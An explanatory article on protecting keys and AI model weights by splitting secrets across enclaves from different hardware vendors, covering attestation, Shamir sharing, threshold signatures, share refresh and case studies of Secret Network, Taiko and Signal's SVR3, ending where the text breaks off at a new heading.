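# Splitting keys and model weights across enclaves from different hardware vendors

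## Enclaves, attestation and how a secret is split

A hardware enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a region of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, whose memory even the computer's owner should be unable to read or alter. Companies use enclaves when they have to keep a secret on someone else's machines, as when a messaging service keeps its users' recovery keys on rented servers or an AI developer runs its model in another company's data centre. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, can be stored encrypted on disk, but the machine needs the decryption key to run the model, and anyone who copies both the files and the key has the model.

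An enclave lets a service stop relying on the operator, the company that runs the machines and can physically reach them. The service relies instead on the vendor, the company that designs the enclave and signs its certificates. A flaw in the vendor's design then exposes every secret that design protects, which is why Dauterman, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on trusting distributed trust*, describe a single type of enclave as a "central point of attack". They propose spreading a system over several trust domains, groups of machines that tend to fail together, such as one enclave type in one cloud. For a key, this means splitting it into shares and giving each share to an enclave from a different vendor. An attacker then has to break several enclaves instead of one, provided that the enclaves fail independently.

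### What an enclave protects

Software on an ordinary server runs in layers. A program runs on an operating system, which often runs in a virtual machine, and a hypervisor divides the physical computer among several virtual machines. Each layer can read the memory of the layer above it, so whoever controls the bottom layer can read everything. An enclave is an exception because the processor blocks the lower layers from accessing its memory, and typically encrypts that memory with a key that stays inside the chip.

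Intel's SGX, the older approach, protects part of a single process, so the programmer has to decide which part of the application handles secrets and move it inside. Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Existing software can move in almost unchanged, but a bug anywhere in that much larger body of code can leak the secret. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves rely instead on Amazon's own hypervisor, which splits a small virtual machine off from a customer's larger one and gives it no disk or network connection of its own. This protects the secret from the customer's own administrators, but the protection against Amazon is weaker because Amazon is both the vendor and the operator.

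None of these designs protects against everything an operator can do. According to *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022), the enclave should keep its contents secret and intact even if the cloud provider runs a malicious hypervisor or installs malicious devices, but AMD relies on the provider for availability. The host can always switch the machine off, which matters a good deal once a secret exists only in pieces.

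Physical attacks are a harder limit. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues at Google, 2024) describes a service that runs inside enclaves, possibly on machines that a third party owns, and holds the keys to data from users' phones. The paper counts the data-centre operator, who has direct access to the processor and memory, among the adversaries. Yet it rules attacks such as listening in on the memory bus out of scope, because they take great sophistication and have no known remedy. It also rules out flaws in the processor itself. The paper defends the design by arguing that privacy holds as long as either the hardware maker's guarantees hold or nobody has compromised the rest of the platform. This is a fair point against an outsider, but if the operator is the attacker, the second condition has already failed and privacy depends on the hardware maker's guarantees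 alone.

*CoVault* (De Viti, Sheff and colleagues, 2022) lists the known ways enclaves fail: leaked root keys, attacks on attestation, a compromised vendor, side channels (working out a secret from timing or memory access patterns) and electrical attacks that corrupt memory.

### Attestation

Before a service sends a key to a remote enclave, it needs evidence that the enclave exists and runs the right program. Attestation supplies this evidence as a signed statement from the hardware. Intel describes the chain of signatures for a TDX virtual machine in *Infrastructure Setup*, a guide for companies that offer TDX machines, and in the definitions for its certificate service.

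1. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware computes hashes (short fingerprints) of its initial code and data. These are the measurements. Any change in the code gives a different measurement.
2. The virtual machine creates a fresh pair of keys and asks the hardware for a report. The report contains the measurements and a field that the virtual machine fills in itself, for instance with its new public key, or with a random number from the verifier that proves the report is recent.
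3. The Quoting Enclave, a small Intel program on the same computer, confirms that the report comes from this computer and signs it with the attestation key. Intel's name for the signed report is a quote.
4. Another Intel program, the Provisioning Certification Enclave, vouches for the attestation key by signing a statement that genuine hardware created it. The key it uses for this is unique to the processor or platform and to its firmware version.
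5. Intel issues a certificate for that platform key, and the certificate leads up to Intel's root key.
6. The verifier follows the signatures from the quote to the root. It then compares the firmware version, the measurements and the virtual machine's own field with the values it expects.

If everything matches, the verifier encrypts its secret to the public key in the quote, so only the enclave can decrypt it. This step, called key release, can have much stricter rules than requiring a single match.

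AMD's chain is shorter. A separate security processor on the chip produces the report and signs it with a key unique to that chip, the VCEK. AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP* tells customers to check the chain from the VCEK through an intermediate key to AMD's root key. According to the IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service*, each VCEK certificate corresponds to particular firmware patch levels, so a verifier can refuse machines that lack a patch.

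A verifier checks signatures rather than hardware, and it trusts them because they chain up to the vendor's root key. Someone who extracts the attestation key from one machine can therefore sign quotes for enclaves that do not exist, and someone with the vendor's root key can certify machines that do not exist. Revocation helps only after a delay, because the data used to check a quote, including the lists of revoked certificates, expires 30 days after download. A verifier that relies on a stored copy may keep accepting a bad machine for weeks. Besides signing certificates, Intel receives the platform's shared keys when an owner registers a machine. The keys are encrypted so that Intel's registration service can read them, and under direct registration Intel stores them.

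Intel's Quoting Enclave for TDX is an SGX enclave. An attack on SGX that extracts the Quoting Enclave's signing key therefore lets the attacker forge TDX quotes as well, even if TDX's own isolation is sound. Because of this dependency, splitting a secret between SGX and TDX is closer to using one enclave type than two.

### Cutting a secret into shares

The mathematics for splitting a key predates enclaves by decades. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) addresses the problem that a key kept in one well-guarded place can be lost in a single accident, while each backup copy is another thing to steal. In its k-of-n sharing, the key is split into n shares and a threshold k is chosen. Any k shares rebuild the key, and k − 1 of them reveal nothing about it.

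When all the shares must be present to recover a secret, it can be split simply with XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where the bits differ. For the four-bit secret 1011, the first two shares could be the random strings 0110 and 1100. The third share is the XOR of the secret and those two strings, which is 0001. The XOR of all three shares is 1011 again, but anyone missing even one share has only random bits.

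Shamir's method allows k to be smaller than n. It works because two points determine a straight line, three points a parabola, and in general k points a polynomial of degree k − 1. The secret is the value of the polynomial at zero, and the shares are its values at 1, 2, 3 and so on. All the arithmetic is modulo a prime number, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime.

Take a 2-of-3 sharing of the secret 11 modulo 17. Two shares should suffice, so the polynomial is a line, q(x) = 11 + ax, and the dealer picks a at random. Suppose a = 5. Then:

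- q(1) = 16
- q(2) = 21, which leaves 4
- q(3) = 26, which leaves 9

Suppose the second share is lost, leaving only q(1) = 16 and q(3) = 9. The slope is (9 − 16)/(3 − 1), or −7/2. Modulo 17, −7 is the same as 10, and dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 9, because 2 × 9 = 18, which is the same as 1. So the slope is 10 × 9 = 90, which is the same as 5. Subtracting the slope from q(1) gives q(0) = 16 − 5 = 11, the secret.

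A thief with only the first share knows that the secret and the slope add up to 16, but not that the two numbers are 11 and 5. A secret of 0 fits with a slope of 16, a secret of 1 with a slope of 15, and so on, with exactly one slope for each of the 17 possible secrets. Because the dealer picked the slope at random, the share leaves all of those secrets equally likely. More computing power does not help the thief. The same argument holds for a prime large enough for a real key.

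Shamir also observed that a share does not need to be larger than the secret. Even at that size, three shares of a model's weights take up three times the storage, so the usual approach is to encrypt the weights once and split only the key, which is a few dozen bytes long.

### Using a split key

Splitting a key into shares protects it in storage, but not when the shares are combined to use it. In Shamir's example of a company that signs its cheques digitally, the signing machine reads three executives' cards, builds a temporary copy of the key and destroys it afterwards. Anyone who controls the machine while it holds that copy gets the whole key. Similarly, if three vendors' enclaves hold the shares but one vendor's enclave combines them, a flaw in that enclave's design is enough to expose the key.

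*NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) defines a threshold scheme as one in which several parties jointly run a cryptographic algorithm without combining the key in any single place. This is possible because a Shamir secret is a weighted sum of its shares. For shares 1 and 3 in the example, the weights are 10 and 8, and 10 × 16 + 8 × 9 = 232, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 17. If a calculation only needs the secret multiplied by some number, each holder can multiply its own weighted share by that number, and the results will add up to the correct answer.

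Schnorr signatures have this form. The signer produces r + cs, where s is the signing key, r is a random number used only once and c is a number that depends on the message. If c = 4, the first holder computes 4 × 10 × 16, which leaves 11 when divided by 17, and the third computes 4 × 8 × 9, which leaves 16. Their sum is 27, which leaves 10, the same remainder as cs = 4 × 11 = 44. Neither holder should send its result alone, because that would reveal its share, so each first adds a random number, and the sum of these random numbers is r.

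Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024) specify this idea in full in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*. In the first round, the signers publish commitments to their random numbers. In the second, each sends its part of the signature, and a coordinator adds the parts up. The result passes the same check as an ordinary signature, so verifiers need no new software. The drawbacks are that the enclaves must exchange messages for each signature and that they depend on good randomness. An ordinary signer can derive its random number from the message and the key, but Connolly and colleagues warn that doing this in the threshold setting would let an attacker recover the entire key.

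FROST's specification describes a trusted dealer who creates the key and hands out the shares, and who therefore holds the whole key at one point. In distributed key generation, the parties create the shares together, and the key never exists in one place. Official standards for such methods are still some way off. By October 2026, NIST, the American standards agency, had collected 60 preliminary write-ups in three rounds but had not yet confirmed the deadlines for full submissions.

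This method works much better for signing keys than for the keys that protect model weights. Large files are normally encrypted with a symmetric cipher such as AES, which can't be computed as a simple weighted sum, and Brandão and Peralta describe symmetric primitives as threshold-unfriendly. An AI developer can split the key to the weights for storage, but to run the model at speed it will probably have to rebuild the key inside one enclave, unless it accepts the much heavier computation needed to work on shares of the weights themselves.

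### Replacing the shares

A stolen share stays useful for as long as the other shares stay the same. An attacker could take one share from an Intel machine this year and another from an AMD machine two years later, long after Intel has repaired its flaw. Shamir noted that choosing a new polynomial with the same constant term replaces the shares without changing the secret. Old shares then cannot be combined with new ones to recover it.

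Refreshing the shares without a dealer who knows the secret took longer to work out. *Proactive secret sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) describes a protocol in which the holders do it themselves. Each holder picks a random polynomial whose constant term is zero and gives every holder, including itself, the polynomial's value at that holder's position. Each holder then adds the values it has been given to its old share. Because the added polynomials all equal zero at zero, the shares change but the secret stays the same.

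In the 2-of-3 example, suppose the three holders pick 3x, 9x and 12x. These add up to 24x, or 7x modulo 17. The first share goes from 16 to 6, the second from 4 to 1 and the third from 9 to 13. The new first and third shares, 6 and 13, still give the secret, 11. An attacker who combines the old first share, 16, with the new third share, 13, gets 9 and cannot tell that it is wrong.

Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret that has to last five years. Refreshing the shares weekly gives an attacker one week, instead of five years, to collect enough of them. Holders have to erase their old shares, however, and an intruder who is present during a refresh counts as present both before and after it. The full version of the protocol, which also copes with holders that send false values, needs a majority of honest holders, so it suits a 2-of-3 split but not a 3-of-3 split.

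Erasing old shares is particularly difficult for an enclave because the host controls the disk and can keep an encrypted copy of every share the enclave stored there. An attacker who later obtains the enclave's storage key can decrypt those copies too. A refresh is therefore only as effective as the enclave's means of making old storage unreadable.

### Replicated keys and split keys

Using several enclaves does not by itself make a secret safer. If the secret is replicated, each enclave holds a full copy, usually so that the service keeps running when one machine fails. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Teedao* that breaking any one enclave then reveals the secret, however secure the others are. Replicating it across enclaves from different vendors is worse than using only one vendor, because the attacker can choose the weakest.

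Suppose an attacker has a 0.1 probability of breaking each vendor's enclaves in a given period, independently of the others. If a key is replicated across three vendors, breaking any one vendor's enclaves exposes it, so the probability of exposure is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. With a 2-of-3 split, the attacker must break the enclaves of at least two vendors, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. With a 3-of-3 split, the attacker must break all three, which has probability 0.1³ = 0.001.

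The owner can also lose the key if a machine dies or an operator switches it off. If each enclave's copy or share disappears with the same probability of 0.1, again independently, the ranking reverses. With a 3-of-3 split, losing any one share means losing the key.

| Arrangement | Attacker obtains the key | Owner loses the key |
|---|---|---|
| One enclave | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Replicated across three vendors | 0.271 | 0.001 |
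| 2-of-3 split | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 3-of-3 split | 0.001 | 0.271 |

Of the three larger arrangements, only the 2-of-3 split protects better than a single enclave against both theft and loss. A 3-of-3 split makes sense where the owner can replace the secret or keeps a backup elsewhere, though the backup could also be stolen.

These figures are for one period, and refreshing the shares matters more over several. Over five periods, an attacker who can keep old shares obtains a 2-of-3 secret with probability about 0.37. That probability falls to about 0.13 if the holders refresh the shares after each period and the vendor has by then fixed any vulnerability the attacker used.

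The values of 0.1 are made up, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. The assumption that the three vendors' enclaves fail independently matters more. Without it, multiplying the probabilities is wrong. A common cause that breaks all three with a probability of 0.01 would make the 3-of-3 split at least ten times as likely to fall as the table suggests. Xu and colleagues assume that different enclave hardware requires distinct exploits. In support, they show that published attacks on SGX have mostly exploited speculative execution and side channels, while those on AMD's SEV have mostly exploited memory encryption and attestation. This is some evidence that one exploit rarely carries over unchanged. Independence also requires that a capable attacker who has broken one design is no more likely to break the next, and the published attacks are weaker evidence for that.

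### Vendor, operator and country

Shares can be held in enclaves from different vendors and on machines run by different operators. The vendors or operators can also be subject to different countries' laws. Each kind of separation protects against a different kind of failure, and a design can have one without the others.

Splitting a secret across enclaves from different vendors protects it against a flaw in one vendor's design or a leak of one vendor's signing keys. This protection depends on the number of vendors, so adding shares without adding vendors does not increase it. Dauterman and colleagues note that few companies make secure hardware, so a system with many trust domains has to use some vendors twice. For example, a 3-of-5 split over three vendors might put two shares in enclaves from each of the first two and one in an enclave from the third. Any two vendors' enclaves would together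 hold at least three shares, so an attacker would need only two breaks, the same as in a 2-of-3 split with one share per vendor.

Using different operators guards against someone with physical access to the machines. De Viti and colleagues deliberately forgo this protection, putting enclaves from independent vendors in the same data centre for fast connections and relying on the hardware to keep the parties apart. A flaw in one vendor's chip then exposes one party, but an operator with a physical attack that works on several chips could reach all of them. Different operators are also of little use if one person can log in to everything. Dauterman and colleagues consider a developer who rents virtual machines from several clouds and puts one share in each. Anyone who steals the developer's credentials gets every share. Ideally, they would have separate organisations run the servers, but this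 takes considerable coordination. They propose enclaves as an easier alternative. These would let users check which code each server runs, but servers running the same code also have the same bugs.

Splitting a key among companies from different countries guards against a legal order from a single government. A key split across Intel, AMD and Amazon enclaves in three companies' data centres has three vendors and three operators, but all three vendors are American, so the US government could try to compel all of them, wherever the machines are.

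## Secret Network: one vendor's flaw exposes a whole network

Secret Network is a blockchain with many independent operators, but its enclaves all run on Intel hardware and hold the same key. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers, called validators, copy and check. Anyone can read the transactions on most blockchains, but Secret Network users encrypt theirs and send them to smart contracts, which are programs that every validator runs inside an SGX enclave. Each enclave must therefore be able to decrypt every transaction. The developers chose the simplest way to do this, which was to give every enclave that joins a copy of one secret, the consensus seed, from which it derives the network's other keys.

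### Extracting the seed

In 2022 a group of researchers obtained the seed by joining the network with a cheap PC, as they describe in sgx.fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*. They used ÆPIC Leak, also called xAPIC, a flaw in certain Intel processors that lets someone who controls a computer read leftover data the processor failed to clear. The flaw and the code to exploit it had been public since 9 August 2022. The attack took three steps.

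1. The researchers bought a widely available PC with an affected processor.
2. They followed Secret Network's ordinary instructions for setting up a node. The PC's enclave passed attestation, received the seed and saved it to disk in encrypted form.
3. Without contacting the network again, they made the enclave load the seed and used the flaw to read it during decryption.

Only the third step took any skill, and two teams did it by different methods. To prove this, the researchers signed a message with a private key that only the enclaves should have known, and then destroyed their copies of the live network's keys. In The Block's *Secret Network says it resolved risk from Intel hardware vulnerability* (2022), Andrew Miller of the University of Illinois, one of the lead researchers, called their find "the master decryption key for the whole network".

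The PC passed attestation even though the flaw was already public, because Intel's attestation service keeps accepting unpatched machines for a while after disclosure to give their owners time to update. The fix comes in a BIOS update, which each computer maker has to release for its own models. Across six SGX flaws that the researchers surveyed, this took almost two months. Intel had planned to start rejecting machines without the ÆPIC Leak fix in March 2023, seven months after disclosure, but later moved the date up to 29 November 2022. On 4 October, the day after they heard from the researchers, Secret Network's developers stopped all registrations by revoking the credential that new nodes needed for attestation. For the eight weeks before that, anyone with a vulnerable PC could have joined.

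It is unclear whether anyone else did so maliciously. Secret Network (2022) counted about 20 vulnerable machines that had joined since August, including the researchers' own, and traced nearly all the others to known participants. It put the affected nodes at less than 5% of the total, but because the key is replicated, an attacker needs only one. The count may also be incomplete. sgx.fail explains that someone with a sound node could have used it to prepare a copy of the seed for a vulnerable PC without registering that PC on the blockchain. Secret Network called offline attacks implausible and was confident that no data had leaked. No evidence suggests otherwise, but the registration records would not reveal an attacker who used an unregistered PC.

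### Why a patch could not restore past privacy

With a stolen seed, an attacker can decrypt old transactions as well as new ones because of how users encrypt them. Every enclave derives a private key s from the seed. The network publishes S = sG, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve and computing s from S is infeasible. To send a transaction, a user picks a random number u, computes uS and derives an AES key from the result to encrypt the message. The encrypted message goes onto the ledger together with U = uG. An enclave then computes sU, which equals uS because both are suG, and derives the same AES key.

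Anyone who steals s can repeat that calculation for every U on the ledger. The ledger is public and permanent, so the thief doesn't need to have recorded the transactions as they happened. With the seed, a thief could have decrypted every private transaction since the start of the chain then in use, and the stored data of every contract. The thief could also have read new transactions for as long as the network kept the same seed. The researchers worried most about mass surveillance of users' finances.

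The users' money was mostly safe, because the seed lets its holder decrypt transactions but not forge them, and the validators still check each one. However, a thief with the seed could steal digital assets whose value lies in hidden data, such as a token that contains a login key, and could profit by trading ahead of other people's orders.

Patching a processor prevents further thefts through it, but anyone who already has the seed can still decrypt the data on the ledger. In November 2022 Secret Network expelled the vulnerable nodes, deleted their secrets and readmitted them only after they were patched. An operator who had joined and backed up the disk before the deletion could still extract the seed years later. The developers also started work on replacing the seed, which they said would limit any compromise to historical data. If the key had been split across enclaves from several vendors,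 one stolen share would not have been enough to decrypt that historical data.

### WireTap and the networks' answers

The 2022 attack needed a processor that leaked the seed itself. An attacker can also get a replicated secret by forging an attestation, and the same researchers did this with PowerDVD, a Blu-ray player for PCs that keeps disc keys in an SGX enclave. They used an older attack, Foreshadow, to extract the attestation key from an unpatched Intel processor. They then used that key to pass off an ordinary program as a genuine enclave, and the service that supplies disc keys sent them to the program.

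WireTap, an attack that researchers disclosed on 30 September 2025, did the same to blockchains, this time with a server processor. The researchers attached a device that records traffic between the processor and its memory, and according to SecurityWeek they obtained the machine's attestation key within 45 minutes. The equipment cost less than $1,000. After 2022, Secret Network had limited new nodes to server-class hardware because it considered consumer hardware easier to attack, but WireTap worked on server-class hardware too, specifically Intel's third-generation Xeon servers.

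The researchers demonstrated the attack on four networks: Secret Network, Phala, Crust and Integritee. They joined Secret Network's test network with a forged attestation and received its seed. On Phala, which also runs private contracts, they obtained the keys that encrypt contract data, which let them decrypt contracts across the network. On Crust, which stores files, the attack could let a machine falsely claim to be storing them.

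Secret Network replied that its latest upgrade had already closed the network to new nodes, limited it to a list of trusted ones and replaced the seed. It planned to admit new nodes by a vote of the network's participants, though nodes in Microsoft's Azure cloud could join without one. Phala (2025) said the attack had not affected its live network. A fixed group of nodes called gatekeepers guards Phala's master key, and no new gatekeeper had joined since the network started. Phala still shut down its SGX machines and moved to Intel's TDX and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, describing TDX as hardened against memory-bus attacks. Four weeks later, another group of attacks, TEE.fail, forged TDX attestations in much the same way.

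DePIN Hub's *Crust and Phala-Network Security Clarifications* (2025) preserves Crust's reply that the attack requires physical control of particular server hardware and is therefore very hard to carry out. This is a weak defence for a network that strangers can join, since an attacker can buy the server. Integritee does not appear to have answered publicly. Intel (2025) maintained that its enclaves' protection does not cover physical attacks of this kind, so no patch is coming.

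Oasis, another blockchain with private contracts, was not one of the four. It attributed this partly to keeping its keys on an older generation of SGX that encrypts memory differently, though that generation has had its own flaws, including Foreshadow. Two other measures seem more useful. A node needs approval from the network's governance to join the committee that manages the keys, even if its attestation is valid. The keys that encrypt transactions also change every epoch, a fixed period, and the enclaves then erase the old ones. In the notation above, s no longer exists, so a later thief can't use the U values on the ledger. An attacker who breaks in during an epoch can still read that epoch's transactions.

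These answers all involve control over who may run a node. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 essay by someone at the blockchain company Ritual, found that every network that published a response either already had such controls or added them. The WireTap researchers had recommended this. BuilderNet, a system run by the research company Flashbots for assembling Ethereum blocks, already had such controls. It admits operators from a list of approved addresses, which matters because the TEE.fail researchers forged an attestation for a test copy of it.

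### Proof of Cloud

Someone has to maintain a list of approved nodes, and open networks exist largely to avoid relying on such a gatekeeper. Proof of Cloud is meant to replace the list with a check of each machine's location. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes two roots of trust. The chip maker certifies the processor, and the data-centre operator vouches for its location. A forged attestation would then not be enough to join, because the forger's server is in a garage or laboratory rather than a data centre.

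An alliance that includes Secret Network, Phala and Oasis is building a registry of such machines, which for now relies on human witnesses. zkVerify (2025) reports that at the alliance's first ceremony, members attested five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb, using random challenges and checking the TDX quotes live. Phala describes a service that lets anyone confirm where every node is and detect one that has moved. According to the Ritual essay, however, the public could not yet query the registry, inspecting processors one by one does not scale, and the planned cryptographic checks and continuous monitoring were not in use. Intel has announced an alternative in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a given processor, but the tools had not shipped.

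Even a finished Proof of Cloud would only add a condition for joining, and a machine that met it would still receive the whole key. According to sgx.fail, customers who rented a node from a cloud company could not have used the 2022 flaw to extract the seed, but the company's administrators plausibly could have. A network that admits only cloud machines therefore depends on the cloud companies as well as Intel for its security.

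### Accepting several vendors and needing several vendors

None of these measures forces an attacker to break a second vendor's enclave. Adding enclave types to a network can force this or make the network less secure, depending on the rule for using them. A network accepts several vendors if a node may join with an enclave from any of them, and needs several vendors if enclaves from at least two must take part before the network can do anything.

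If a network accepts several vendors and gives every enclave the same key, each added vendor gives attackers another way to get that key. On an open network, an attacker can buy a machine from the weakest vendor and attack it at home. Phala was therefore right to shut SGX down instead of running TDX alongside it with the same keys. Adding NVIDIA's hardware makes private AI practical on Phala, but it doesn't make the data harder to steal, because an AI workload that uses a TDX processor and an NVIDIA GPU puts its data in both, and a flaw in either one can expose it.

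Phala's announcement does not describe its master key as split between vendors. Oasis names only Intel hardware for its key manager, and Secret Network's seed is still a single secret that every admitted enclave receives. BuilderNet's allowlist restricts who can run an enclave but does not require a second vendor.

Requiring two vendors' hardware to agree is more common for checking results, where the aim is correctness, than for keeping secrets. Taiko is a rollup, a system that processes transactions outside Ethereum and then has to prove to a contract on Ethereum that it did so correctly. It requires two proofs of each result. L2BEAT, a site that tracks such systems, describes an earlier rule under which both proofs could come from SGX enclaves running different Ethereum software. This guarded against a bug in one of the programs, but a flaw in SGX could have undermined both proofs.

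In June 2026 an attacker stole about $1.7 million from Taiko without breaking any hardware, as BlockSec's *~$4.1M Lost* (2026) explains. SGX has a debug mode in which the host can read an enclave's memory. An enclave in this mode has the same measurement as a normal one and differs only in a separate attestation flag, which Taiko's contract did not check. The key that identifies Taiko as the publisher of its enclaves was in a public code repository. The attacker used this key to start Taiko's genuine program in debug mode, registered the enclave as a prover, read the enclave's own signing key from memory and signed proofs of transactions that had never happened. Taiko required two proofs, and BlockSec does not report which second proof the attacker used. If both came from enclaves that had passed the same faulty check, requiring two added no protection.

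L2BEAT's *Taiko Alethia* reports that since August 2026, at least one of the two proofs has had to be a zero-knowledge proof. This kind of proof shows mathematically that a computation was done correctly, and anyone can check it without trusting the hardware it ran on. Taiko's *Proving System* lists the permitted pairs, which no longer include two SGX proofs, so a flaw in SGX alone can no longer get a false result accepted. However, the rule does not require a second hardware vendor, and it keeps nothing secret, since Taiko publishes the data behind its results on Ethereum.

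A network could apply the same kind of rule to two enclave vendors, but each enclave would have to read the data to check the result. The following figures assume two vendors that fail independently, each with probability 0.1.

| Rule | Attacker reads the data | Attacker gets a false result accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Accepts either vendor, both hold the key | 0.19 | 0.19 |
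| Needs both to agree, both hold the key | 0.19 | 0.01 |

Adding vendors or operators strengthens correctness, because one honest party can notice a discrepancy, but it weakens secrecy, because one dishonest party can leak. The middle column would fall to 0.01 only if the vendors held shares of the key and no single enclave held the data.

Splitting the key between vendors could partly protect a blockchain. If enclaves from two vendors held shares of Secret Network's key and decrypted each transaction jointly, the validators' enclaves would still see the transactions they process. Breaking one would expose new transactions and the current contents of the contracts, but no longer the ledger's whole history. However, the enclaves holding the shares would have to exchange messages for every transaction. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* lists slower responses,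 lower throughput and heavier network traffic as drawbacks of secret-shared computation, and notes that they make it a poor fit for a network spread around the world. In 2022 Secret Network proposed companion networks that would compute on encrypted data and so depend less on enclaves. Three years later, it responded to WireTap with a new seed and a list of trusted nodes.

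## Signal's key recovery across three enclave types and three clouds

Signal, a messaging app with tens of millions of users, also relied on SGX alone at first to protect users' secrets. In 2024 its engineers and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published a design that splits each user's secret across enclaves from Intel, AMD and Amazon in three clouds. It is an unusually well-documented attempt to require enclaves from several vendors rather than merely accept them, although Signal now appears to rely on Intel's enclaves again.

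### A short PIN and a limited number of guesses

Only users' own devices can decrypt Signal messages. Someone who loses their phone therefore also loses their account settings, contact list and group memberships, unless Signal keeps an encrypted copy. The key to that copy has to survive the loss of the phone, so it has to come from something the user remembers, and most people can't remember much more than a four-digit PIN. The cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out in *A few thoughts about Signal's Secure Value Recovery* (2020) that anyone holding the encrypted data could try all 10,000 four-digit PINs within seconds or minutes.

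A PIN this short is safe only if something limits the number of guesses. Signal's own server could count them, but then a dishonest employee or a hacker could switch the counter off. Security researcher Wladimir Palant judged in *Does Signal's secure value recovery really work* (2020) that such a limit would be little better for users than uploading their data unencrypted. Joshua Lund announced Signal's solution, Secure Value Recovery (SVR), in *Technology Preview for secure value recovery* (2019). An SGX enclave stored the secret and counted the guesses, so that even Signal could not get around the limit.

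Both critics objected that everything then depended on SGX. Palant listed several attacks on it, including Plundervolt, LVI and SGAxe, all less than a year old at the time. Signal archived the code of this first version in October 2023, and Signal's *Secure Value Recovery Service (Beta)* directs readers to its successor, SVR2. SVR2 runs on newer SGX servers and recovers better from crashes, but according to Signal's *Secure Value Recovery Service v2/3* it supports only SGX, so the critics' objection still applied.

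### Three domains that never see the PIN

Signal designed the third version, SVR3, to remove that dependence. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes three trust domains: Intel SGX machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, AMD SEV-SNP machines in Google Cloud and Nitro enclaves at Amazon Web Services (AWS). Recovery needs all three (a 3-of-3 split). The idea comes from Dauterman and colleagues, who had suggested using it for encrypted backups but had not built anything. Three of them also worked on SVR3.

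A 3-of-3 split of the secret would be only as strong as the weakest vendor's enclave if each enclave released its share to anyone who entered the right PIN. Each enclave would have to store a value to check the PIN against, so an attacker who broke one enclave could test all 10,000 PINs on that value and then enter the correct one to get the other two shares.

SVR3 avoids this with a version of password-protected secret sharing by Stanislaw Jarecki and colleagues. Each domain holds a separate random key for every user and uses it to compute an oblivious pseudorandom function. A pseudorandom function turns an input and a key into an output that looks random to anyone without the key. "Oblivious" means that the phone gets the output for its PIN without revealing either the PIN or the output to the domain.

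Signal computes the function on an elliptic curve, but powers modulo a small prime work the same way. Suppose the user's PIN hashes to 3, the domain's key for this user is 5, and all arithmetic is modulo 23.

1. The phone picks a random number, 4, and computes 3⁴ = 81, which leaves 12. It sends 12 to the domain.
2. The domain raises 12 to the power of its key. 12⁵ leaves 18, and the domain sends that back.
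3. The phone removes its random number by raising 18 to the power 3, which leaves 13. This works because powers of 3 repeat every 11 steps modulo 23, and 4 × 3 = 12 is one more than 11.

The result, 13, is the same as 3⁵, the hashed PIN raised to the domain's key. The domain has received only 12, which the phone could have produced from any other PIN with a different random number.

To store a secret, the phone splits it into three shares and masks each share with the output from one domain. To recover it, the phone sends a disguised PIN to all three domains, removes the masks and combines the shares. A wrong PIN gives the wrong masks, so the shares don't combine into anything useful. Because the domains can't distinguish a right PIN from a wrong one, each counts how many times it has computed the function for a user and deletes that user's key after u times. After recovering its secret,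 the phone can store it again, which starts a new count.

The domains never communicate with each other. Connell and colleagues decided against a scheme that needed less computation because its servers had to be set up together, so a security upgrade in one cloud could have forced them to redeploy all three. Before contacting any domain, a user without their old phone has to log in with a code sent by text message. This keeps strangers from using up someone else's guesses, because an outsider has to take over the phone number before making any.

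### How many guesses an attacker gets

If n domains each allow u computations, they allow nu in total. Each guess at the PIN uses one computation from each of the k domains whose shares it needs, so an attacker gets at most nu/k guesses, rounded down, before too few keys are left to recover anything.

Three domains with u = 10 allow 30 computations in total. With k = 3, as in SVR3, the attacker gets 10 guesses. With k = 2, the attacker would get 15, five with each of the three possible pairs of domains. Against a PIN chosen at random from 10,000, those guesses succeed with probability 0.1% and 0.15% respectively. The attacker's real odds are better because many people choose dates or simple patterns.

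Connell and colleagues state the same limit for an attacker who has already broken up to k − 1 domains. Their proof assumes that every domain still enforces its limit, but an attacker who has stolen a domain's keys can compute its function as often as they like. In a 3-of-3 split this makes no difference, because each guess still needs every intact domain, and each of those stops after 10 computations. In a 2-of-3 split with one broken domain, each guess needs only one of the two intact domains, so together they allow 20 guesses. In general, with b domains broken and b less than k, the attacker gets at most (n − b)u/(k − b) guesses, rounded down.

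| Domains broken | 3-of-3: guesses | 2-of-3: guesses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 15 |
| One | 10 | 20 |
| Two | 10 | Unlimited |
| Three | Unlimited | Unlimited |

An attacker who compromises all three domains gets the keys but not the PINs. To recover a user's secret, they have to compute the masks for each possible PIN and check which resulting secret decrypts the user's data. The domains no longer limit the number of guesses, so for a four-digit PIN this is the search Green described, which takes minutes at most. Having to guess gives real protection only to users with a long password.

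Losing one share of a 3-of-3 split loses the secret, but this matters much less here because phones keep their own copy of the secret and can store it again. Users lose the secret only if their phone goes missing between a domain's failure and the new backup. Signal's developers write in the SVR code documentation that they would rather discard every secret in the system than leak one. Connell and colleagues considered a 2-of-3 split, but it would have meant assuming that most cloud operators are honest and that nobody would find a remotely exploitable flaw in the enclaves.

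### Keeping the count from going backwards

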